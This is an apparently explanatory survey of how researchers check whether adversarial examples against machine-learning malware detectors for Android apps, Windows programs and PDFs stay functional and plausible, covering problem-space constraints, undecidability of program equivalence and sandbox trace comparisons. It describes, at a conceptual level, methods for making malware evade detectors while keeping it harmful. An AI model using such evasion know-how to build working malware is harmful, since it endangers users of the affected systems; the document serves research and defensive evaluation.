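# Checking whether adversarial examples are realistic: what machines can verify and what needs human judgement

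## What has to be checked, and why no single test settles it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. In the best-known cases, a change to a photograph's pixels that people hardly notice makes an image classifier name the wrong thing. Security software uses similar models to sort programs, documents, web pages and network traffic into harmful and harmless, and those models have the same weakness. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input and not the trained model, for example by altering a harmful program until the detector no longer flags it.

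A program may no longer start after a few of its bytes are changed, whereas a photograph with a few changed pixels is still a photograph. Anyone who tests a malware detector by attacking it therefore has to check whether the altered program still does what the original did and whether it would pass for an ordinary program if somebody looked at it, as well as whether the detector erred. Researchers can check some of this with an automated check, a test that a machine runs on the altered object without a person judging each case. For the rest they use human review, either by lay raters or, in an expert review, by people trained in the domain, such as programmers or malware analysts.

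### Objects and their numerical descriptions

Software first reduces a program to a row of numbers, and the detector's model judges those numbers rather than the program itself. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues formalised this step in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020). They write Z for the problem space, which contains the real objects an attacker must deliver, such as programs, texts or web pages, and X for the feature space, which contains the numerical descriptions the model receives. A feature mapping φ: Z → X turns each object z into its vector x = φ(z).

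An invented detector for Android apps looks for four features and adds up the weights of those it finds. Permission to send text messages counts +2, code that calls the text-sending function +1, a settings screen −1 and a well-known advertising module −1. The detector flags any app whose total is above 1.5. A malicious app that secretly texts expensive numbers has the permission and the call but no settings screen or advertising module. Its feature vector is (1, 1, 0, 0) and its total is 3, so the detector flags it.

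In the feature space, the smallest change that evades the model is to turn the first 1 into a 0. The resulting vector, (0, 1, 0, 0), totals 1 and is not flagged. But an app with this vector contains the call without the permission, so Android refuses the call and the app sends nothing.

Adding a settings screen and an advertising module also brings the total down to 1, this time without changing the malicious code. But a working advertising module needs permission to use the internet, and if the detector also counted that permission, at +1, the total would climb back to 2. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for by-products like this, which the attacker has no use for but the object needs in order to work.

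The inverse feature-mapping problem is how to get from a vector back to an object. For software, φ is usually neither injective nor surjective, so many different apps share one vector and some vectors belong to no app. The problem is easier for images, because either the pixels are themselves the vector or φ is at least differentiable, which lets the attacker trace the model's error back to individual pixels and see which way to change them. Quiring's (2021) thesis on the relation between the two spaces likewise holds that most application areas lack a one-to-one relation and that feature-space attacks do not carry over directly.

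Part of what makes a vector realistic can go into the attacker's calculation. If hᵢ(x) is the model's score for class i, an attacker who wants the model to choose class t looks for a change δ that minimises

f_t(x + δ) = max_{i≠t} hᵢ(x + δ) − h_t(x + δ)

while δ satisfies a set Ω of feature-space constraints. The value is negative exactly when t has the highest score. Ω may require pixel values to stay between 0 and 255, or it may allow the attacker to add features to a program but not to take any away. An add-only rule would have excluded the app without its permission.

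Attacks that ignore such rules often break them. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) reports that on network intrusion and phishing data, 82% of the adversarial examples from state-of-the-art algorithms violated the constraints of their domain in the worst case. Enforcing the constraints raised the model's accuracy by up to 34%, so some of its apparent weakness came from inputs that no attacker could have sent.

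However, rules on vectors cannot express every requirement on real objects. For example, if a vector does not record program size, no rule on it can require an altered program to be about as large as ordinary programs. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can succeed only if an attack exists in the feature space under Ω. The converse does not hold in general. It holds if the attacker also knows, for every permitted δ, a way to alter the object that yields exactly x + δ and keeps the object valid. This condition is roughly met for images but seldom for software. The number of vectors that fool the model is therefore an upper limit on the number of working attacks, provided the search in the feature space missed none.

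### Four constraints on the altered object

A problem-space constraint is a condition that an altered real object must meet for the attack to count as valid. Pierazzi and colleagues collected four such constraints that were scattered across earlier work, and they want attack designers to state all four explicitly.

The available transformations, written 𝒯, are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. For example, the attacker may set an image's pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255, or give a program extra operating system calls that have no effect. The attacker applies several transformations one after another, T = Tₙ ∘ … ∘ T₁, to turn the original object z into the altered object z′ = T(z).

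Preserved semantics means that the altered object keeps the behaviour or meaning that matters from the original. Altered malware must still do its harm, but a cosmetic change, such as a different menu colour, would not matter to an attacker.

An altered object is plausible if, seen on its own, it looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Source code, for instance, should look as though a programmer wrote it.

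An attack is robust to preprocessing if the adversarial example z′ is unchanged by routine processing that involves no machine learning, such as image compression, a noise filter or a tool that removes unused code from programs. Formally, A(z′) = z′ for every operation A in a set Λ. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues on this ground. That attack added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app behaved as before, but a scan for permissions that the code never uses could remove the added entries.

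A machine can test the equation A(z′) = z′ once somebody has decided which operations belong in Λ. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, because the attacker only needs the processed object to still fool the model. Compression, for example, changes the pixels of almost any photograph, including one that nobody has tampered with, but an attack may survive it.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), the extended journal version of the 2020 paper, lists "absent artifacts" in place of robustness to preprocessing. The new name emphasises the traces that an alteration leaves in the object rather than what processing does to the object. The 2020 paper had already criticised an attack by Rosenberg and colleagues for leaving artefacts that simple tools detect without machine learning.

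Researchers who work on text arrived at a similar list. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) summarises four requirements from Morris and colleagues: semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion. The altered sentence must keep its meaning, contain no new grammatical errors, stay close to the original in its characters, and not look suspicious in context. A word from Shakespeare's English would look suspicious in a modern academic paper even if it were a perfect synonym. A grammar checker can look for errors, and a few lines of code can measure overlap. Meaning and suspicion, which correspond closely to semantic preservation and plausibility, are harder to check.

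Studies of text and images often check only for label preservation, which means that people assign the altered object the same class as the original, even if its full meaning has changed. If an attacker changes "the plot is dull" to "the acting is dull" in a film review, the label is preserved because the review is still negative, although the sentence now makes a different complaint. Whether label preservation is enough depends on what the attacker needs the text to do. A spammer who has to advertise a particular product cannot swap it for another one, even if readers would still call the message spam.

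### One test compares two objects, the other looks at one

The formal definitions of semantics and plausibility differ in what goes into the test. For semantics, Pierazzi and colleagues assume a suite Υ of automated tests. Each test is a function

τ: Z × Z → {0, 1}

that takes the original and the altered object together and returns 1 if they agree. The authors write ⟦z⟧_τ for what z does during test τ, and they count z and z′ as equivalent with respect to Υ if ⟦z⟧_τ = ⟦z′⟧_τ for every τ in Υ. For plausibility they assume a set Π of "(typically) manual" tests. Each of these is a function

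π: Z → {0, 1}

that takes one object and returns 1 if it looks to a person like a valid member of the data. With both definitions in hand the whole attack becomes a single problem: minimise f_t(φ(T(z))) over the available transformations T, subject to every τ in Υ, every π in Π and every A in Λ.

Because τ takes two arguments, the original can serve as the reference for correct behaviour. To test whether a rewritten sorting program still sorts, a machine runs both programs on the same list and compares the outputs. It needs no definition of sorting, so it can easily repeat the test thousands of times. However, the test requires the original. An attacker has it, and so does a researcher who evaluates an attack, but a defender who receives a suspicious file usually does not.

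The automated test also depends on human judgement, because somebody has to choose Υ and so decide which behaviour counts. One suite may compare only the final output, while another may require the same trace of instructions. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attacker might want the traces to match to avoid suspicion when an analyst watches the program run. Two programs can be equivalent under the looser suite but not under the stricter one.

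Reviewers judge plausibility by what they believe genuine objects look like, and they differ in experience and in how closely they look. A machine can compare an object with statistics of known genuine objects, but that check is in effect another classifier, which will miss some things itself. Giving reviewers the original as well does not help much, because they will notice changes side by side that nobody would notice in the altered object alone. Pierazzi and colleagues are not wholly consistent about whether plausibility involves such a comparison. They informally describe qualitative properties that the attacker must preserve while turning z into z′, which suggests a comparison, but their formal test π receives only one object. The single-object reading fits most victims and analysts better, though the comparison fits an analyst who has an earlier version of the same program on file.

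Neither test can replace the other. A malicious program padded with ten thousand pointless calls may produce the same outputs as the original and still look absurd to anyone who reads its code. An ordinary calculator app looks genuine but is useless to an attacker. Even the original program passes every semantic test if it is left unaltered, because its behavior hasn't changed.

The paper says that verifying plausibility "may be hard to automate" and may require human analysis. It notes that earlier work often relied on user studies in which domain experts judged the results, including rewritten programs and eyeglass frames built to mislead face recognition. This describes what researchers have done and leaves room for exceptions. A machine might do the whole job where being genuine only means obeying written rules. Oddly, researchers mostly leave plausibility to people, though no theorem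 forbids an automatic test for it, while they automate checks of semantics, where a general automatic test for program equivalence is mathematically impossible.

*DroidBreaker* (2026), a paper on attacks against Android malware detectors, requires practical changes and semantic preservation but does not strictly require plausibility or robustness to preprocessing. It argues that effective preprocessing may be harder to build than researchers often claim, and that plausibility remains a largely theoretical requirement because prior work never validated it empirically. The point about plausibility is too strong if applied to every domain, given the user studies on source code and eyeglass frames. It applies better to papers that claim to produce plausible apps without showing them to anyone.

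Whether the requirement matters also depends on who will look at the app. *DroidBreaker* describes a plausible app as one that stays inconspicuous to users and to analysts. A user sees an icon and a few screens and never reads the code, while an analyst may read only the code. If an app only has to get past an automatic filter and no analyst ever opens it, strange code does the attacker no harm.

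### Why no program can decide equivalence in general

Pierazzi and colleagues define semantics through tests because equivalence is undecidable: no program can take any two programs and always tell, correctly and in finite time, whether they behave alike. The argument is short. Suppose such a program existed, and call it E. Choose any program P and any input i, and write two more programs:

- Program A prints 1.
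- Program B runs P on i, throws away whatever P prints, and then prints 1.

A always prints 1. B prints 1 if P halts on i. If P runs forever, B never reaches its last line and prints nothing. So A and B are equivalent exactly when P halts on i. We could then find out whether P halts on i, for any P and i, by applying E to A and B.

But no program can do that, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. If a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input, one could use it to write another program, D. D would take a program's text as input and use H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. D would then loop forever if H predicted halting, and halt if H predicted looping. When D is run on its own text, H's prediction about D is therefore always wrong. So H cannot exist, and neither can E.

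Program B is less artificial than it may look, because an attack that copies code from harmless apps into a malicious one builds something similar. If the copied code runs before the malicious code and never finishes, the malicious code never runs.

### What undecidability leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all pairs of programs, but a reliable answer may still be possible for many of the pairs that an attacker produces.

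An attacker can use only transformations that preserve the behaviour of every program, so that any sequence of them does too. Researchers say that such an attack preserves semantics by construction, meaning that they consider the constraint met because they allowed only supposedly safe changes, and they run no check afterwards. Popular choices include renaming a variable consistently throughout a program and adding code without deleting any. Pierazzi and colleagues did the latter in their attack on Android malware, adding slices of working code cut from harmless apps. They also accept plausibility by construction, reasoning that code from real apps will look like real code.

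A guarantee by construction holds only if the change is safe for the particular program and the tool makes it correctly. Renaming variables breaks a program that looks them up by name while it runs. Adding code breaks a program that computes a checksum over its own file and stops when the sum is wrong. To insert code, the tool also has to resolve name clashes, declare new classes and merge resources, and any of these steps can go wrong. If even one altered app crashes on opening, there is a gap in the argument that the method is safe.

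Proofs for particular pairs are possible too. We can prove that a loop which counts to ten halts without having a general halting test, so if P is such a loop, A and B are provably equivalent. A machine can often find the proof by itself for short programs without loops and with inputs of fixed size. The proof gets harder as it has to model more. A malicious app interacts with the operating system, the network and a remote server, and a proof about its behaviour is only as good as the description of all three.

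Most researchers rely on testing. If two programs always give the same output for the same input, a single input on which both finish with different outputs proves that they are not equivalent. Matching outputs prove equivalence only if the tests cover every possible input. Two programs that each read a 64-bit number have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so a million successful tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. A program may also loop forever. If it has printed nothing after a minute, it may be stuck or just slow, and no finite wait can reliably distinguish the two. A tester therefore has to set a time limit, which will sometimes reject a slow program that would have given the right answer.

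### When the check itself is wrong

A check can give a false pass, accepting an altered object that breaks the constraint, or a false rejection, refusing one that meets it. The time limit just mentioned causes false rejections, as does requiring identical output from programs that print the current time. Testing too few inputs causes false passes. A claim that a method preserves the constraint by construction comes with no check, so every object that the method breaks counts as valid.

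Human reviewers can also err in both directions, missing oddities when they are tired and rejecting clumsy but genuine programs when they are suspicious. To tell how much of the suspicion comes from the attack, researchers have to mix unaltered objects in with the altered ones and see how often reviewers reject the unaltered ones.

False passes matter most for the attack success rate, the figure that papers usually put first. This is the share of attempts that fool the model, and papers often report it without regard to whether the altered object is valid. Suppose an attacker alters 100 malicious programs, an automated check accepts all of them, and 80 get past the detector. The reported success rate is 80%. If 30 of those 80 no longer do any harm when run, the check was wrong to accept them, and the true rate is 50%. False rejections make the reported rate too low, because they remove valid,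 successful attacks from the count. The two errors can cancel, so a correct rate does not prove that the check was sound. A researcher who has measured both error rates can correct the figure.

A check's error rate on ordinary programs may not hold during an attack. Many attacks run the check inside their search: they keep altering the program until it fools the model and passes the check. If breaking the program makes it easier to fool the model, as deleting the text-message permission did, the search will tend towards broken programs that the check misses. A check that wrongly accepts one in a hundred broken programs chosen at random may accept a much larger share of those the search finds.

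## Android malware: when a program that installs no longer works

An Android app is distributed as an APK, a compressed file that holds the manifest, bytecode and resources such as images and screen layouts. An attacker without the source code unpacks the APK, edits its contents, repacks them and signs the new file, because Android installs only signed apps. Each step can break the app. Some errors are obvious immediately because the tools cannot build a new APK, but others appear only when the phone loads the altered code or when a background task fails to start.

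For a long time researchers rarely checked for this damage. In *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022) surveyed 32 attacks from 2012 to 2022. Their table lists no functionality test for about 20 of them, and only a test that installs and starts the app for three more. They attribute the gap to a common belief that the changes leave the app intact, which they do not accept as a substitute for testing.

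*When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), an earlier paper from Berger's group, tested altered apps for both functionality and maliciousness, and the results varied on both. The paper argues that a scanner may still classify a broken app as malware, but the app threatens no user, so it is useless to the attacker.

### From a rebuilt file to matching behaviour

*DroidBreaker*, by Scano and colleagues, compares the tests used for ten attacks from 2017 to 2023. The tests fall into five levels, and none of the ten attacks reached the fifth.

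| Level | What has to happen | Earlier attacks tested at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Repackaging | The tools build and sign a new file | 10 of 10 |
| Installation | Android accepts the file | 8 of 10 |
| Launch | The app starts | 7 of 10 |
| Execution logs | The app runs without a fatal error, or writes an expected message to the log | 4 of 10 |
| Execution traces | The altered app makes the monitored calls that the original made | 0 of 10 |

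Scano and colleagues call the first two levels smoke testing and the other three runtime testing. Others draw the line elsewhere. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (2019), Pierazzi and colleagues use "smoke test" for installing and starting their altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Surveys can also disagree about whether an attack was tested at all. For an attack called Android HIV, Berger and colleagues list no test, while Scano and colleagues report a launch that somebody inspected by hand.

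A smoke test, in the narrower sense, never runs the app, so it catches corrupted files but not errors that arise during execution. Launching the app catches crashes at startup. Testers find later crashes by reading Logcat, Android's log of debugging and error messages.

But malware often does its harm in a background service, with no window and no entry in the log. If the altered version of the app from the first section, which secretly texts expensive numbers, never starts its texting service, the settings screen may still open normally and Logcat may contain no fatal error. To notice the loss, a tester has to watch the app's API calls, which are its requests to Android, such as to send a text message or open a network connection. A record of these calls during a run is an execution trace.

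The way testers operate an app also limits what they find. For several of the ten earlier attacks, testers clicked through a few apps by hand. For others, they used Monkey, a tool that sends random clicks and touches, but random input reaches little of an app's code and is hard to reproduce on a second version of the app. Berger and colleagues had already called for automatic clicks and touches instead of only starting the app. They also noted that nobody had settled how many apps a researcher should test.

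### How the two versions are compared

The functionality check in *DroidBreaker* runs the original and the altered app in turn and compares records of the Android functions they call. The testers first extract a list of functions to watch from the original app, keeping only those that matter for security or for describing behaviour, such as functions for data storage, networking and communication between parts of an app. They use the same list for both versions so that differences in monitoring cannot cause differences between the records.

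The testers then install the original app on a physical phone, a OnePlus 6 with Android 11. DroidBot operates the app depth first, following one path through the screens to its end before trying another. Frida records every call to a function on the list, and Logcat collects errors. The testers then reset the phone and repeat the procedure with the altered app. They allow four minutes for each pair.

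Scano and colleagues preferred a phone to an emulator because much modern malware detects emulators and behaves differently on them, and because some apps in their collection lacked the libraries that the emulator's processor type requires.

An altered app passes if it meets three conditions:

1. Its log contains no fatal exception, an error that ends the program.
2. Its log contains no message from the inserted code. This code is supposed never to run, and it carries a logging command that would reveal if it did.
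3. Every monitored function that the original called also appears in the altered app's trace.

The third condition is the one that earlier tests lacked. If C(z) is the set of monitored functions that app z calls during its run, the check requires

C(z) ⊆ C(z′)

where z is the original and z′ the altered app. Suppose the texting app reads the contact list, opens a network connection and sends a text. An altered version that does the first two but sends no text fails. A version that does all three and also reads the phone's location passes, because the condition only runs one way and ignores additional calls.

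Containment also ignores a call's arguments, the details the app supplies to the function. An altered app that calls the text-sending function with an empty message or a nonexistent number still passes the check, although the attacker earns nothing. So does an app that connects to its server and then sends garbled data, because the check compares calls and not the data that leave the phone. Scano and colleagues write that the comparison shows that the altered app follows the same execution flow. The condition does not establish this, because two sets of functions can be identical even when the order and number of calls differ.

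The comparison cannot cover code that the original never ran. Some malicious programs act only on a command from a server, on a certain date or on a phone in a certain country. If the original does not send its texts within four minutes, the text-sending function is missing from C(z), and an altered app that can no longer send texts will pass. A longer run or a better script reaches more of this code, but not all of it.

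The condition can also reject altered apps that still do their harm. Many malicious apps contain a working game or tool, and the condition does not separate harmful calls from the other monitored calls. If an altered app still sends its text messages but fails to load an advertisement, it may miss one monitored call and be rejected, although an attacker would be satisfied with it. False rejections can also happen by chance, for instance when a server responds during one run but not the other.

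Scano and colleagues ran only 50 apps per attack because, they say, the comparison takes so long. Each set of 50 took a little over three hours of phone time, not counting installation and resets. At four minutes per pair, a single phone would need about 15 days for the 5,330 malicious apps that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked in one experiment.

### Results at each level

The retest covered DroidBreaker and three earlier attacks. AdvDroidZero, which He and colleagues published in 2023, assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the detector and can only query it. ADE comes from *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020). The transplantation attack, from Pierazzi and colleagues, inserts code from harmless apps. The smoke tests covered 100 altered apps per attack and the runtime tests covered a random 50, except where the software produced fewer.

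| Attack | Smoke test | Crash logs | Call traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 66/100 | 42/50 | 28/50 |
| ADE | 100/100 | 20/50 | 8/50 |
| Transplantation attack, as released | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| Transplantation attack, after one repair | 100/100 | 0/50 | 0/50 |
| Transplantation attack, after a second repair | 100/100 | 50/50 | 32/50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100/100 | 50/50 | 46/50 |

The smoke test was almost useless for predicting the final result. All 50 ADE apps passed it, but 30 crashed when the testers ran them, and 12 of the 20 that kept running did not make all the calls that the original app made. AdvDroidZero did worst on the smoke test, yet a far larger share of its apps than of ADE's passed the trace comparison. The crash log was a better predictor, but relying on it alone would have meant accepting 14 AdvDroidZero apps that failed the trace comparison.

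For AdvDroidZero, Scano and colleagues also calculated what this does to the success rate. With up to 40 queries per app, the attack fooled a widely used detector called Drebin in 84% of cases. Multiplied by the share of apps that passed the trace comparison, the figure drops to 48%. The corresponding figure for DroidBreaker drops from 94% to 86%. (28/50 would give 47% for AdvDroidZero. The published rate is an average over two collections of apps, so rounding probably explains the difference.)

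These rates are uncertain because each comes from only 50 apps. The 95% confidence interval for AdvDroidZero's pass rate of 28/50 runs from about 42% to 69%. Its adjusted success rate could therefore lie between roughly 36% and 58%, which is still far below 84%. The interval for DroidBreaker's 46/50 runs from about 81% to 97%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance in the choice of apps is unlikely to explain the gap.

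The multiplication also assumes that apps that fool the detector work as often as other altered apps. They may work less often, because an attack that needs many changes to get past the detector has more chances to break the app. An average over all altered apps would hide this difference. Running only the apps that fool the detector would show how often they work.

It is also unclear what happened to the 34 AdvDroidZero apps that failed the smoke test. If the testers had drawn their 50 apps from all 100, the sample should have included about 17 of these, but only eight apps in it failed at the crash-log level. The 50 therefore seem to come mostly or entirely from the 66 that passed, in which case only about 37% of the altered apps worked (0.66 × 0.56). Whether 48% is still too high depends on whether the original 84% counted apps that would not install, which the paper does not specify.

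An older, independent result for ADE comes from Li and Li, who tested a few of their own apps in 2020. They altered 800 malicious apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that passes files to about 70 virus scanners. They then tried to run ten of these apps, chosen at random, in the analysis tool CuckooDroid. Two were excluded because they did not run even in their original form. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but did not run, and three failed to install. Li and Li concluded that keeping the malicious functionality intact needed more research.

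Three out of eight is 38%, close to the 40% of ADE apps that ran without a crash in the retest, though with a sample of eight the match could be luck. Three of the eight apps failed to install in 2020, while none of the 100 in the retest did, possibly because the two teams used different samples and devices. Li and Li had reported that most of the apps they checked were broken, but they did so in their paper's discussion section, so readers who took only the evasion figures would have missed it.

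### Code that never runs can still break an app

Pierazzi and colleagues claim that their attack preserves an app's semantics by construction. It adds code without deleting any, and it places the new code behind a condition that is always false, so the phone never executes it. They also ran a test in an emulator, but they acknowledge that it could not explore every path through an app.

Pierazzi and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in 100% of cases in all four of their experiments, but that figure excludes apps on which FlowDroid, the research software that inserts the code, stopped with an error. According to the paper's appendix, FlowDroid finished without error for 89.5% of the apps in the easiest experiment and 73.3% in the hardest. An attacker who tried every app would have succeeded at those rates at best, since some finished apps might not work. Pierazzi and colleagues defend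 the exclusion by arguing that bugs in a prototype place no theoretical limit on the attack. This is a reasonable way to assess whether such an attack can exist, but less so to estimate how many working apps the software produces.

When Scano and colleagues ran the released software, it built only four of 100 apps against Drebin and none against a hardened version of that detector. They contacted Pierazzi and colleagues and tried several settings before changing the software. A small change to the always-false condition let the software insert its code, and all 100 apps then installed, but all 50 that they ran failed at startup.

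The apps failed because of code they did not need to run. Along with the inserted pieces, FlowDroid had added copies of Android's own classes, and these copies carried a marking that Android's format does not allow for classes. Android checks bytecode when loading it, before running it, and this check rejected the altered apps. The argument from construction covered only the code that would run, so it missed this problem. After Scano and colleagues removed the unnecessary classes, all 50 apps ran without crashing.

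The final trace comparison is harder to interpret, partly because the paper reports two different results. Its table has 32 of 50 apps passing (64%), while its text has 38 (76%). The difference from DroidBreaker's 92% is clear if 32 passed, but 38 would put it near the limit of what chance could produce in samples of this size.

On either count, at least a dozen apps ran without crashing but did not repeat all the monitored calls. Scano and colleagues suggest that the inserted conditions still influence execution, even though the code behind them never runs. This is possible because the phone must evaluate a condition even if it is always false. But they do not trace where individual apps lost a call, and ordinary variation between two runs could account for some of the losses. Running each unaltered app twice and counting how often the second run misses calls made in the first could help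 separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

The retest refutes the broad claim that adding code cannot harm an app, at least for this software on this version of Android. It is weaker evidence against the idea behind the attack. Every repaired app ran, so most of the trouble came from faulty tools, and a better tool might almost always preserve behaviour, though confirming this would require running the apps it produces. The same applies to DroidBreaker. The paper describes some of the tool's changes as inherently safe, such as adding a permission to the manifest, but the tool's 46 passes out of 50 are better evidence of safety.

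### A test run by a competitor

Scano and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were presenting a new attack that competed with the old ones. But they repaired the transplantation attack twice and published the improved results next to the bad ones. They did not repair ADE, which they say would have required rewriting much of it. ADE produced no valid app from their own collections, so they tested altered apps that Li and Li had released. They ran AdvDroidZero in its original form. The low figures for ADE and AdvDroidZero therefore describe the published software, and repaired versions might do better, as the transplantation attack did.

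The testers were less even-handed in explaining failures. Of the four DroidBreaker apps that failed in the first set of experiments, two had lost essential files when the unpacking tool opened them, apparently because their makers had protected them against repackaging. These two also broke when the testers unpacked and repacked them without any other change. For the other two, Frida could not reconstruct the full trace because some classes were missing when it started recording. The paper concludes that the attack caused none of the four failures.

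That may be correct, but the two pairs should be counted differently. The first two apps are useless to an attacker whatever broke them, so they should count as failures. The other two may work, and count against DroidBreaker only because the measurement failed. Frida may also have failed on some of the competitors' apps, but the paper does not report a similar investigation of those. Two such errors in 50 could hardly explain AdvDroidZero's 22 failures, but they would matter if the tools' results were closer.

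In the functionality test, Scano and colleagues repacked the unaltered originals of only the two apps that had already failed. Repacking all 50 originals would have been a simple control, showing how many apps break from repacking alone, whichever attack is used. They did use a similar control when they measured how many VirusTotal scanners flagged their apps, submitting the originals with only the signature changed to separate the effect of a new signature from the effect of the attack.

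The second condition of the check may also make the test slightly stricter for DroidBreaker than for the other attacks. It checks for messages that DroidBreaker's inserted code would write. Apps from the other attacks presumably contain no such messages, so they cannot fail this condition.

However, the retest used a phone running Android 11, which came out in September 2020, after the papers on ADE and the transplantation attack. Pierazzi and colleagues drew their apps from 2017 and 2018, and report that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator. Both reports could be right, since an older Android version may have accepted the faulty classes that Android 11 rejected. The newer result matters more for an attacker today, but 0/50 is weak evidence that the original paper misreported its own experiments, because the retest did not include the older system.

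The apps were also easier to modify than malware in general. Scano and colleagues left out packed apps, whose code is compressed or encrypted until the app runs, to avoid crashes unrelated to the attacks. They also selected apps made for Android 8 to 11. Pass rates may be lower for packed malware, which is difficult to take apart and rebuild.

*DroidBreaker* reports that none of the ten earlier attacks published code for its functionality test. Scano and colleagues list theirs as open, so other groups can repeat the comparison as long as the tools keep working. In 2022, Berger and colleagues called for a standard, continuously maintained test. They had tried CuckooDroid, which Li and Li used to test their apps in 2020, and found that it no longer worked.

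## Windows programs and PDF files: what a sandbox run can show

Researchers who attack Windows malware detectors often run the altered file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records the file's behaviour. The record includes the files the program opened, the network addresses it contacted and its API calls (requests to Windows). A script then compares this record with one from the original file, as an automated check of semantic preservation. Most of the studies below used Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox intended mainly for analysing malware.

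Windows programs, like Android apps, can fail at several levels. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) distinguishes between keeping the file format valid, keeping the program able to run and keeping it malicious. According to the survey, if the modified program behaves broadly as the original did in a sandbox, that is reasonable evidence that it still runs and is still malicious. The strength of this evidence depends on which behaviour the script compares and whether the program did anything in the sandbox.

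### PDF malware: a sandbox inside the search

A malicious PDF typically exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes an attack that started with PDFs whose hidden code downloads more malware once the victim opens the file. The attack randomly deleted some of a PDF's internal objects and inserted or substituted others from three harmless PDFs. It sent each variant to both the detector and the Cuckoo sandbox. It then kept the most promising variants, changed them again, and stopped when one fooled the detector and still behaved maliciously.

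The sandbox consisted of 16 virtual machines with Windows XP and an old version of Acrobat Reader. They had no internet connection, but a simulator answered their network requests. When the hidden code tried to download more malware, it received useless files, but the request showed that the code had run. The judge therefore recorded which hosts and web addresses the PDF requested and compared them with those requested by the original.

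Xu and colleagues also tried a tool that takes less computation than a sandbox run. It finds malicious code in a PDF but doesn't confirm that a PDF reader would run it. The tool wrongly passed many files because many of the random changes left the code in the file but stopped it from running.

Running every variant also let the attack delete content. Earlier researchers had often assumed that an attacker could only add content, because deleting any would break the malware. Of the 2,859 working variants that fooled Hidost, one of the two detectors, 2,098 (73%) involved deletions. Some variants lost a keyword that marks JavaScript code, but Acrobat Reader still ran the script.

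The attack found a working variant for all 500 original PDFs against both detectors. Xu and colleagues report that the random search often produced broken variants, but not how many failed the sandbox check. The search replaced each broken variant with the original PDF or one of the best variants so far. The number of failures would not change the success rate, but it would show how much an attack without the check would have overstated its success.

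The sandbox did not test plausibility. In one example, the attack turned a one-page PDF of 36 kilobytes into a 68-page PDF of 504 kilobytes, and the detector's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The malicious behaviour was unchanged, so the variant passed. A victim might find the extra pages odd, but by then the hidden code has probably run. The pages could matter more if an analyst or a mail filter examines the file before anyone opens it.

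The sandbox runs took more than 90% of the computing time. One desktop computer could test about 1,000 variants an hour, and the whole search took just under six days against PDFrate, the other detector, and about two days against Hidost. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), which attacked the same 500 PDFs, used nine machines for the sandbox and one for everything else. These two studies show that running every altered malware file in a sandbox is feasible for a few hundred originals. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) calls this "inefficient and unrealistic", which may be true for an attack that produces millions of files.

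### Why two runs of the same program differ

Even an unaltered program may behave differently each time it runs. Xu and colleagues ran each of the 500 original PDFs ten times and took the most frequent set of requests as the file's reference. On average, 95% of a file's runs matched its reference, but for the least consistent file only half did. When they used the network addresses in the recorded traffic instead, the average fell to 85%, and for at least one file the most frequent result appeared in only one of its ten runs.

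If a judge runs a working variant once and requires it to show the reference behaviour, the judge will wrongly reject the variant about 5% of the time on average. This does little harm during a search, which can produce another variant, but it matters when researchers are measuring what share of altered programs still work.

*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes of this variation. The amount of free memory and the speed of the network connection may differ between runs. Windows may switch between the program's parallel tasks in a different order. Some malware also makes random choices or stays dormant before it acts.

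Suppose a program steals passwords by reading the password file (F), connecting to a server (C) and sending the data (S). In some runs it also checks for an update (U) or writes a log entry (L). An attacker adds a harmless call (N) to fool a detector. The overlap in the table is the number of distinct calls that two runs share, divided by the number of distinct calls that appear in either run.

| Run | Recorded calls | Overlap with the original's first run |
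|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | F, C, S, U | 100% |
| Original, second run | F, C, S, L | 60% |
| Altered program that works | F, C, S, N | 60% |
| Altered program that no longer sends the data | F, C, U, N | 60% |

An overlap of 60% is not evidence of damage here, because two runs of the original can differ about as much. The score also doesn't distinguish the working version from the broken one. It is more useful to check for the calls that the original makes in every run, which here are F, C and S. The working version makes all three, but the broken one does not make S.

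### Five runs before and five after

Digregorio and colleagues applied this idea when testing Tarallo, their attack on detectors that judge a program by its sequence of API calls. Tarallo adds calls to the program and leaves the existing ones in place. It gives the new calls valid arguments and restores the program's state afterwards, so they should not disturb the rest of the program. Because a general proof of equivalence is impossible, Digregorio and colleagues also ran each program in Cuckoo five times before the change and five times after, for up to five minutes per run.

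If O₁ to O₅ are the sets of calls from the original's runs and M₁ to M₅ those from the altered program's runs, the altered program passes if

O₁ ∩ O₂ ∩ … ∩ O₅ ⊆ M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ M₅

In other words, any call that appears in every run of the original must also appear in at least one run of the altered program. The comparison includes the calls' arguments, so an altered program that contacts the wrong server can fail. *DroidBreaker*'s check on Android ignored arguments. Digregorio and colleagues leave out runs of the original with no recorded calls, because a single such run would mean that no call was common to all runs, and every altered program would pass.

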